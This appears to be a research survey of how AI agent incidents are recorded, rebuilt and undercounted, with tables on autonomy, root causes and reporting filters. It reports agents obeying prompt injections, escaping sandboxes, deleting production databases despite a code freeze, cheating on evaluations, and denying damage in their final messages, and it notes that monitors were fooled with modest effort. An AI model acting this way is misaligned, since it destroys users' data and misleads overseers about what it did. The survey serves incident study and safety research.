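Kumar and colleagues label each incident by the highest level of autonomy the agent showed in it, regardless of how the product was marketed. EchoLeak is an "assistant" case because Copilot retrieved the malicious email while answering a user's request. An approval-gated copilot needs explicit confirmation for consequential steps. Replit's agent was semi-autonomous. The Remoteli bot of 2022 was fully autonomous because it chose and posted text in a continuous loop without human approval.

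The next table divides each group by disclosure class. "Field events" combines in-the-wild events and safety failures, and "research" combines responsible disclosures and demonstrations.

| Autonomy | Records | Field events | Realized, all records | Realized, field events | Realized, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
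| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At each level of autonomy, the share of records with realized harm closely follows the share that are field events. The share with realized harm is low for assistants because 76 of their 83 records come from researchers, whose work rarely causes harm. Among field events alone, realized harm is common at every level, occurring in 86% of those involving assistants and 91% of those involving fully autonomous systems.

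One way to correct for the different mixes is direct standardization, which asks what each group's share would be if all groups had the same mix of classes:

standardized share = sum over the four classes of (class's share of all 487 records × group's realized share within that class)

For the full catalogue, this gives 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so the steep rise disappears. But the figure for approval-gated copilots depends almost entirely on three field events, and Kumar and colleagues consider groups that small too weak to support any conclusion.

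The standardized figures don't show that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, those accidents would enter the registry as safety failures and raise that class's share among autonomous systems. Standardization would then remove part of the effect it was supposed to reveal. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often people use agents at each level of autonomy, or compare agents that differ only in autonomy.

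### Half the records from ten sites

A few publishers supply much of the registry. Its largest source is Embrace The Red, the blog of one security researcher, who published vulnerability reports almost daily in August 2025. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts from that month, on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Devin.

Kumar and colleagues recalculated the 24% after removing large sources, grouping records by the website of the first source listed for each.

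| Records included | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without Embrace The Red | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sites | 67 of 166 | 40% |

Removing the blog removes 75 records, none of which is a realized harm. One person who spends a month publishing vulnerabilities can therefore noticeably lower the registry's apparent rate of harm. The ten largest sites account for 170 of the 336 records but only 14 of the realized harms. The 40% figure is no better an estimate of risk than the 24% figure, because it just describes a different selection of records.

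The standard 95% interval for 81 out of 336 records is 20% to 29%, but it doesn't account for this problem because it assumes the records are independent. Kumar and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the share. They drew whole websites instead of single records, so all the reports from one site were included or left out together. With 10,000 draws, the interval was 15% to 38%. Even that may be too narrow, since researchers on one project can publish on several sites.

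### One curator's labels and a company's interest

One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records with the existing labels visible. This kind of review is good at catching omissions and obvious mistakes, but it can't show whether someone working from the source alone would choose the same category, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement. CSET's procedure for the AI Incident Database is stronger on this point because two annotators classify every incident independently.

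The missing test matters most for judgments such as who acted. The curator flagged that label as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the catalogue. The catalogue labels the agent as having acted in 33% of records, but Kumar and colleagues found that this share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how they resolved the disputed cases. This range accounts only for disagreements that the curator noticed. The number of records in the trigger field's residual "other" category is also 113, so nearly a quarter of the events have no named trigger family.

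The registry's makers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company. A month before the freeze, Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, which sells security and compliance tools for AI models and agents. When it announced the purchase, Anaconda (2026) advertised that Enkrypt AI had found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities in the tools that agents use. Sahil Agarwal, Enkrypt AI's co-founder and chief executive, is one of the paper's five authors. The registry's website sorts records using Enkrypt AI's risk taxonomy.

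Kumar and colleagues declare the conflict of interest and say it could affect both collection and coding. A company that sells protection benefits from a long list of dangers, but separating realized harm from demonstrations makes this list look less alarming, because only 184 of the 487 records have a harmed party. Readers can check individual decisions through the source links. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running when the data were frozen.

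### Fields that stayed empty

According to its website, the registry records whether a safeguard existed and whether it held. But for 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguard performed, so Kumar and colleagues leave safeguards out of their statistics. Failed safeguards are also more likely to be reported than successful ones, so this field would be a poor measure of how well safeguards work even if it were filled in for more records.

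The records also contained too little information to analyze financial loss, the agent's authority or whether the damage was reversible. A database that was recovered, as Lemkin's was, and one that was permanently lost therefore count equally as realized harm.

The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records. Public reports often include the command that caused the damage but not what else the agent could have done or which permission setting would have prevented the damage. A tester can therefore use the registry to find events worth recreating, but has to reconstruct the agent's permissions.

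## Reported incidents rebuilt to test their causes

Wang and colleagues attempted this kind of reconstruction for 96 incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident as an offline simulation, runs an agent in it and checks whether the same damage recurs. The purpose is to test causes, because a category such as "wrong target" is a claim about why harm happened, and often the only evidence for it is what a journalist, a company or a victim concluded afterwards.

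### Checking 253 reports against their sources

ROGUE-AI's search agents found 253 incidents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026. For each one, another agent looked for the most detailed account it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or a statement by the victim, and compared it with the record. It confirmed 168 records as written and 76 (about 30%) after a correction, usually of a number, date or model name. Most of these corrections were probably too small to change an incident's category. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

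One of the two contradicted reports would have added a false case to the count of no-attacker failures in any registry that relied on it. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* spread the story in English. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found human error and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

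The Financial Times reported that an Amazon agent, Kiro, caused an outage in December 2025 after it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", as The Standard quotes it. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the outage user error, "not AI". Wang and colleagues still kept the incident and rebuilt it. Their choice is defensible because Amazon's statement leaves open who or what ran the deletion, whereas TV4 denied that any AI took part. An agent may have chosen to delete the environment and been able to do so only because someone had given it the wrong permissions.

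An incident qualified for rebuilding if the agent's own choice of action caused the harm and the rebuild would not require training a model. These rules excluded failures of a vendor's infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. They left 199 incidents, 29 of which are documented only in news reports.

### Nine root causes

Two language models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, labeled every incident with a setting and a root cause. They also recorded whether there was an adversary and what harm followed.

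| Root cause | Why the agent's action led to harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | It obeyed text from a web page, email, document or other untrusted source (prompt injection) | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or put up for confirmation | 27 |
| Goal overreach | It left its assigned scope to reach its goal, for example by escaping a sandbox | 27 |
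| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, amount or unit | 25 |
| Untrusted component | It relied on a tool, package or rule file that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner, such as a code freeze | 8 |
| Fabrication | It stated false facts or results, and someone relied on them | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error grew into the harm | 2 |
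| Manipulation | A person or another agent talked it into the action | 1 |

Of the ten settings, coding agents have the most incidents (67), followed by vendors' own evaluation environments (30), and cloud operations have the fewest (two). Each class combines one setting with one root cause. Of the 90 possible classes, 38 contain at least one incident, and 14 of those contain exactly one. The largest class, prompt injection against coding agents, contains 27 incidents.

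Agreement between the two models ranged from a kappa of 0.65, on whether an agent's decision caused the harm, to 0.88, on the adversary. They assigned different labels on at least one question in 134 incidents, and a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, chose the final label in those cases. GPT-5.6-luna later relabeled 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels and chose the same root cause in 55 of them, a kappa of 0.70. This suggests that a new coder would change about one root cause in four, and perhaps more, since GPT-5.6-luna had already helped to decide some of the labels.

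Each incident gets only one root cause, which is part of the difficulty. If several fit, the codebook's rule is to use the one closest to the agent's decision. "Unchecked authority" applies only when no other cause does, so it is partly a residual category.

The deletion of the DataTalks.Club course platform in February 2026 shows how much the rule compresses. Wang and colleagues label it "wrong target". Fortune (2026) named a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. The engineer responsible, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, described a longer chain:

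1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put a new website into the same infrastructure setup as the course platform. Claude Code had advised against it.
2. The file that records which infrastructure exists stayed behind on an old computer, so the agent created duplicates of systems that were already running.
3. Grigorev copied the old files over while the agent was deleting the duplicates, and did not notice that the agent had unpacked them and replaced the current record with the old one.
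4. The agent ran a command that destroys everything on record, which now included the live platform.
5. Nothing protected the database from deletion, and the automatic backups disappeared along with it.

Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy Grigorev could not see. "Wrong target" describes step 4 accurately, but a change at any other step could have prevented or reduced the loss.

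### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

Wang and colleagues also sorted the 199 incidents by the kind of evidence for them. Two groups of similar size share almost no causes.

| | Demonstrated by researchers on a shipped product | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 89 | 72 |
| With an adversary | 88 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |
| Leading causes | Untrusted instruction | Wrong target (23), unchecked authority (21), goal overreach (10) |
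| Typical harm | Disclosure of data | Loss of data (32) |

The remaining incidents are 28 from vendors' evaluations and ten attack campaigns described in threat reports.

A taxonomy built only from demonstrated attacks would distinguish many ways of planting an instruction but might have no category for an agent that deletes the wrong folder, since 23 of the 25 wrong-target incidents happened in the wild. A taxonomy built only from harm in the wild would divide deletions into detailed categories but could leave prompt injection, which caused 41% of all eligible incidents, under "other". In both cases, researchers could code incidents until no new categories appeared and still not notice what was missing.

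The contrast comes partly from how each kind of evidence is produced. Security researchers look for attacks and publish what they find, but an ordinary accident isn't a vulnerability they could report. When agents are in real use, an owner notices a missing database at once but may never learn that an agent sent a file to a stranger. Finding two injections among 72 incidents is therefore weak evidence that injection rarely causes harm.

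Researchers can also study leaks that involve no attacker. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave agents 12 harmless tasks, in areas such as customer support and office work, to see whether the agents would expose sensitive information. Their categories include failing to consider who will read a message and using more data than a task needs. Researchers would be unlikely to derive either category from a collection of injection attacks.

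The share of real harms without an attacker, 86% (62 of 72), also depends on which incidents are included. In the Agent Incident Registry, failures without an adversary make up 47% of the records with realized harm (87 of 184). The registry includes misuse and cases in which the AI system was the target, while ROGUE-AI leaves out agents with malicious owners and counts the ten attack campaigns separately. Adding those ten to the 72 would lower the share to 76%. Labeling errors matter less, because GPT-5.6-luna disagreed about the attacker in only six incidents in the blind relabeling. Even if all six were among the 62 and did involve an attacker, 56 of the 72 (78%) would still have had none.

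The share of incidents without an attacker is also rising quickly. Of the 63 incidents from 2025, only 13 had no attacker. In the first ten months of 2026, 77 had no attacker and 59 had one. Anyone who drew up categories from the 2025 reports would have relied on a set in which about four out of five incidents were attacks.

### How a report becomes an experiment

ROGUE-AI breaks each report down into a claim with five parts. In the rebuild of the Replit deletion, they are:

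- **Task:** fix a broken search function in a demo application.
- **Environment:** a software project under a code freeze.
- **Hazard:** a test suite that shares the production database.
- **Action:** running the tests.
- **Harm:** the loss of production records.

An agent that repairs the search will normally run the tests to check its work. The test setup recreates the table of executives, so running the tests deletes 1,206 records. The project's documentation mentions the shared database, but nothing stops an agent that misses this or doesn't realize that the tests will delete the records.

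The experiment also needs a matched control, which is a copy of the simulation without the hazard. In the Replit control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. The task, the freeze and the reason to run the tests stay the same. If agents destroy records in one version and not in the other, the shared database must be responsible for the difference. The measure is:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

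For example, in a rebuild of an incident where an OpenAI agent accessed Australian health portals without authorization, agents entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 control sessions. The effect is the difference between these two rates, 0.93.

Before any test, a scripted reckless agent must be able to cause the harm in the incident version and unable to cause it in the control. A model, from a different vendor than the builder's, checks that ordinary work leads to the hazard. A build fails if it contains a rule, hint or pressure that is not in the sources. After each session, a program inspects the files, payments and sent mail to determine whether harm occurred. It does not use the agent's own account, because that can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

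Wang and colleagues chose one or two well-documented incidents from each class, then added others, making 108 rebuilds of the 96 incidents. Each of five models usually ran three times in every version. A rebuild counts as supported if harm is significantly more common with the hazard than without it, suggestive if harm occurs but the difference is not significant, and not reproduced if no agent causes harm.

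With 15 sessions per version and no harm in the control, three harmful sessions would give a p-value of 0.11 and five would give 0.02, before correcting for testing many rebuilds. The evidence for a real hazard that causes harm in one session in five can therefore easily be only suggestive.

### How often agents repeated the harm

The table gives the share of sessions with the hazard in which each model caused harm. In the controls, each model caused harm in at most 1% of sessions overall.

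| Rebuilds | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Any attacker | 60 | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Untrusted component | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |

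Rebuilds without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection on all five models, as Wang and colleagues emphasize, though the gap for DeepSeek's model is only one percentage point. Malicious tools and packages caused the most harm, so the finding does not extend to attacks in general. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set.

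In these main runs, 32 rebuilds were supported, 23 were suggestive, 51 were not reproduced and two caused harm but had no control. The paper's headline reproduction rate of 89% comes from a later stage, in which the team examined the 51 failures and tried again.

| How the harm was reproduced | Rebuilds | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with the five models | 57 | 53% |
| Older or weaker models, rebuild unchanged | 23 | 21% |
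| After changes to the rebuild | 16 | 15% |
| Not reproduced | 12 | 11% |

The changes could only give an agent more turns, restore a detail of the product or remove something the report did not contain, and the controls received the same changes. Even so, the 89% figure counts every case in which at least one model caused the harm at least once in some permitted version. The 53% figure is the relevant one for claims about the five main models, and the 32 supported rebuilds are the stronger evidence. Five of those 32 have no control that differs only in the hazard, so part of their effect may come from another difference.

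Differences between individual rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between root causes explained 18% and differences between models 2%. Incidents with the same root cause can therefore carry very different risks, and testing one gives little information about the others in its category.

Wang and colleagues also looked for causes within single sessions. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step, changed one thing at a time, and let the same model choose again several times. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed most of the harm, and in 62 of these, two or more changes each did so. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step or that the agent had not seen the hazard. A codebook with one root cause per incident would leave out a contributing cause in about half of the sessions this method could explain.

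### Whether the named cause was the real one

A supported rebuild shows that the named hazard is enough to make some tested models cause the harm during ordinary work. In the Replit rebuild, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The models differed sharply. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in six main sessions or 60 repeats, which puts its rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also left the records alone when they ran inside the commercial products Codex and Claude Code, and asked for permission because of the freeze.

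The result also doesn't show that the original deletion happened the same way. In screenshots described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that it had run a database push command, whereas agents in the rebuild destroy the records by running tests. Both paths need a connection to production data, and Replit's chief executive expected that separating the databases would "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. The experiment is therefore evidence that a shared database is a hazard, but it doesn't confirm the agent's claim that it panicked.

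The comparison also does not test the broken freeze, which is prominent in the AI Incident Database's description. Both versions include the freeze, so its effect cancels out. Testing it would require a third version with the shared database and no freeze.

Most reports lack the details that would settle such questions. They seldom name the model's version or include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the last tool result before the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes the same problem in incident reporting generally, which relies on public data and so misses an agent's reasoning and browser history. Of the 12 rebuilds that never reproduced the incident, seven are of deletions or cloud failures whose reports give the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The rebuild of Amazon's Kiro outage is one of these seven, so it doesn't show whether Amazon's account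 or the Financial Times's is correct.

A failure to reproduce an incident doesn't refute the report either. EchoLeak worked on the real Copilot in 2025, but no model repeated it in the rebuild. A verdict can also depend on who builds the simulation. When GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, harm occurred in almost the same share of sessions (11 of 30 against 11 of 33), but the two sets agreed on only six of the 11 incidents. Chance could explain some of that disagreement, since each incident had only three sessions.

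Every session in the incident version contains the hazard, while most real tasks do not, so the harm rates do not estimate how often agents cause harm at work. The selection also gives rare classes more weight than their number of reports would, since a class with one incident and a class with 27 both received at least one rebuild.

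## Which harms never reach an incident record

ROGUE-AI can only rebuild an incident that somebody reported. Before an event becomes a record, it has to pass four filters:

- Detection: somebody notices that something went wrong.
- Attribution: somebody connects it with an AI agent.
- Disclosure: somebody who knows about it makes it public or tells a record keeper.
- Capture: a database's editors or software find the account, and the event meets the database's criteria.

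Attribution is hard when outsiders see only an agent's traffic. Transluce is a research organization that looks for agents on the public internet. An October 2026 post in its series *Incident Investigations* describes what may have been an agent searching five archives of historical newspapers, but the model and operator are unknown. People can also wrongly attribute harm to an agent, as when news reports blamed one for deleting a Swedish reality show.

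Few laws require disclosure of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents but does not require the authorities to publish them. California's law covers only the most serious events at a few leading developers, and it does not require public disclosure either. New York will have a similar law from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

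Most general databases depend on the news to capture incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Kumar and colleagues can't measure this kind of bias in their registry because they don't record the language of each source or the country of each incident.

### How the pass rates multiply

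Suppose that in one year agents delete 10,000 databases, and 10,000 workers lose part of a skill because an agent now does that part of their job. The rates in the table are invented, and each is the share of the remaining cases that pass that filter.

| Filter | Deleted database: rate | Cases left | Loss of skill: rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
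| Attribution | 80% | 7,200 | 25% | 500 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 720 | 4% | 20 |
| Capture | 50% | 360 | 10% | 2 |

The two rates differ by at most a factor of five at any one filter, but the final counts differ by a factor of 180. Even if skill loss were 100 times as common as deletion, the database would still contain more deletions (360) than cases of skill loss (200).

Correcting the counts would require knowing the rates, and errors in the rates multiply too. Someone who guessed each of the four rates for skill loss at twice its true value would underestimate the number of cases by a factor of 16.

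Mengesha and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. A raw count depends on the chance that people report an incident, the amount of use (which they call exposure) and the harm per unit of use. A count can therefore double because twice as many people use agents, agents have become twice as harmful, or journalists report twice as large a share of incidents. The researchers prefer to compare trends because a constant bias cancels out, but a new reporting law or a single famous incident could change the bias.

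### METR's 44 incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. METR collected them for a risk report covering February and March 2026. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (reports a developer publishes about a model's behavior and testing) and three from an OpenAI blog post.

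Google and Meta also took part in the assessment, but none of the public cases comes from their documents. METR included every individual incident that a public document described in enough detail, so a company could stay out of this part of the list by publishing less. The absence of Google and Meta therefore doesn't show that their agents behave better. The system card for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, supplied 13 cases, or 30% of the whole list. If Anthropic had published no system cards, the list would have had 23 entries, even though its agents would have behaved the same way.

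The share of entries from METR's own evaluations also depends on what its staff chose to list. They found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated on an evaluation, but listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. If they had listed all of them, METR's evaluations would account for about four-fifths of the entries instead of 41%. The Agent Incident Registry has a similar problem because its largest source is one researcher's blog.

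The way incidents reach the list also affects conclusions about their severity. METR reports that no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and infers that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been less likely to get onto the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic, played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so the test suggests that detection is imperfect but not that current agents escape it.

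METR says it updates the list, but 44 still appears to be the latest count. The Decoder repeated that figure after a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), which METR's president gave before a subcommittee, addresses that incident.

### Harm without a single event

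Incident databases leave out some harms because of how they define an incident. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Harm that builds up over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking, therefore rarely appears in either.

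The omission may distort the picture of who is harmed, as well as the list of categories. In most of the 499 incidents, the people harmed had not used the AI system themselves, and many were victims of impersonation or fraud. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that some cumulative harms, including lost skills, addiction and isolation, may fall mostly on users. If databases could record such harms, users might make up a much larger share of the recorded victims.

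Harms can go unrecorded even when the definition of an incident is broad enough to include them. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes, already includes a "series of events". But the OECD's monitor collects news stories, and journalists seldom report gradual harms, such as a hospital's nurses becoming slightly worse at diagnosis over a year. Workers may also hide the cause of a harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues note that people often conceal unauthorized use of AI at work, which keeps such use out of the databases even if it is common.

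Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for counting harms without waiting for an event. It specifies a group, an exposure, a harm and a period, and the count is the number of cases of that harm in the exposed group during that period. For skill loss, this could be the number of nurses who use a diagnostic agent every day and fail an unaided test each year. Finding that number would take a survey or an experiment, since no incident database includes the nurses who passed.

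The template also shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of the size of a harm. In a trial on chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in the US, the researchers found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three composite entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, probably account for almost all of the 2025 total.

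### What posts on X add

Social media posts can describe events that journalists ignore. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's developers or users. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

Their search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 and found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model filtered these down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored those on a nine-point scale, and 895 scored at least 5. The researchers merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents.

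This method finds incidents too small or technical for the news, and can do so within minutes. Only one incident scored 8. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, had rejected a change proposed by an agent, and the agent then published a blog post shaming the maintainer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that conventional databases systematically underrepresent such behavior.

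The posts are also biased. Many X users work with AI or worry about its safety, and they can only post about problems they notice, so if an agent deceives its user successfully, the user won't post a screenshot of it. The researchers require an image or link, which helps them check claims even though people can fake screenshots, but this excludes harm that leaves nothing to capture or link to. They also require words of alarm, which favors surprising events over routine ones.

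The total also depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182. Opus 4.6 agreed well with two human reviewers on a test set of 52 posts (a weighted kappa of 0.77), but the reviewers agreed less with each other (0.70), so many cases near the cutoff could have been scored on either side of it.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. More discussion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. But the researchers had no figures for how many people used agents each month, so the increase doesn't show that agents became more prone to scheming.

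### What developers and researchers leave out

Another way to look for missing harms is to compare the incident record with what people expect to go wrong. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did this for AI in general in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected 461,181 Hugging Face model cards, which are descriptions that developers publish with their models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of 2,863 different risks.

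They compared the mentions with 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. All three sets used the repository's seven categories. GPT-4o classified the model cards and the incidents, and it matched human labels for 83% of the repository's risks.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
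|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures and limitations | 81% (44% + 37%) | about 40% | 51% (27% + 24%) |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Compared with recorded incidents, developers overstate bias and technical failures and say little about malicious use, while researchers overstate slow social harms and understate misinformation. The developers' emphasis is understandable, because they see a model's errors when they test it but seldom see a stranger use it for fraud.

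Rao and colleagues interpret the gaps in two ways. They call the lack of attention to malicious use and misinformation a blind spot, which treats the incident record as the standard. However, they call it forward-looking when researchers list more social harm than the record contains, because such harm takes longer to appear and is less likely to make the news. Both interpretations may be right, but the shares alone can't establish either.

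If malicious use caused only 4% of harms, those harms would need to reach the database about seven times as often as others to make up 22% of its incidents. If social and environmental harms made up 18%, they would need to reach it about one-fifth as often as others to make up 4%. Neither seems impossible. Fraud has a victim and a measurable loss, and Li, Bickersteth and colleagues suspect that sensational cases such as deepfake impersonation are overreported. The shares for developers and researchers also measure attention, since developers can mention bias in a model card without predicting how often it will occur.

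Within privacy and security, attacks on AI systems and leaks of private information each made up 6% of the risks researchers described. Among incidents, leaks made up 7% and attacks 1%. This resembles the gap between demonstrated attacks and real harm in the rebuilt incidents, though some of the leaks may have begun with an attack that nobody identified. The incidents go up to January 2025 and the model cards to July 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about today's agents. The same comparison could be repeated with agent incidents and agent developers' documentation.

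### Estimating the number that nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two incomplete lists:

estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B / incidents on both

If one database has 120 incidents, another has 100, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 120 × 100 / 30 = 400. The databases contain 190 different incidents between them, so about 210 are missing from both.

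The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers violate this assumption. If their shared sources raised the overlap from 30 to 60, the estimate would fall to 200, and only 40 incidents would seem to be missing. Lists that specialize in different kinds of incident overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

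*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies the same general idea to deadly incidents at sea, using several reporting systems and estimating each group of incidents separately. Separate estimates would also make sense for harms by agents, since deletions and data leaks have different chances of reaching an incident database. But this kind of calculation cannot detect a type of harm that every list excludes.

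Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on agents' actions, where a central program could keep the true count. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and interrupted the programs that forwarded two kinds of log. The estimate also used a third source, the final state of the files and records the agent had worked on. On average, 6.8% of actions appeared in no source.

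With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of which coincided with a laptop sleeping or running low on battery. If those runs are counted as failures, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 300, which Theodoro considers too few to show that the method reached its target of 90%. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same interruptions had affected both logs.

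An estimate can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose actions that the final state could not show at a slightly higher rate than other actions. When the rate was a fifth higher, the intervals contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no reason to distrust them.

For incident databases, this means another collection of news stories would help very little. A better third list would come from people who learn of incidents in some other way, such as insurers or the support staff of cloud companies. The lists would also need a reliable way to show which records describe the same incident. In one of Theodoro's tests, intervals contained the true count about 40% of the time when the program matched records by what an action did, and about 95% of the time when it used exact identifiers. Permanent numbers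 like those in the Agent Incident Registry would therefore help if other databases adopted them.

### Confidential reporting

Aviation directly addresses low disclosure. NASA collects confidential reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which it runs for the US aviation regulator, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses without fear of discipline except in cases of gross negligence, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) stresses that aviation separates operators, regulators and accident investigators. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

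A similar system for agents could collect near misses that companies now have little reason to publish, such as a deletion that a user stopped in time. METR's list shows that companies will share a few incidents on these terms, since two of its 44 cases are anonymous. The rules would also have to cover accidents. *FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of existing reporting forms, describes the form from MITRE, a US research organization, as a channel for adversarial incidents, a description that doesn't fit an agent deleting the wrong folder on its own.

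Confidentiality also makes it harder to derive categories from the reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to contain many reports each, so that nobody can identify the people involved. A new kind of harm with a single report would then be filed under a broad category, and researchers would have no description from which to define a new one. To avoid this, a small group of investigators could read the full accounts and publish only the categories.

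Confidential reporting affects only one of the four filters. If everyone in the invented example disclosed what they knew, the database would contain 3,600 deletions and 50 cases of skill loss. The other 9,950 cases of skill loss would still be missing, most of them because nobody had noticed the loss or connected it with an agent.

### Retained activity logs

Logs can help with attribution and finding the mechanism. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and companies that deploy agents keep complete activity logs, including prompts, outside information, reasoning, actions and messages between an agent's components. Public reports would contain only redacted parts, and investigators could request the rest. The public accounts of EchoLeak don't establish whether Copilot failed to detect that the hidden instructions were malicious or detected this and followed them anyway,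 but such logs might.

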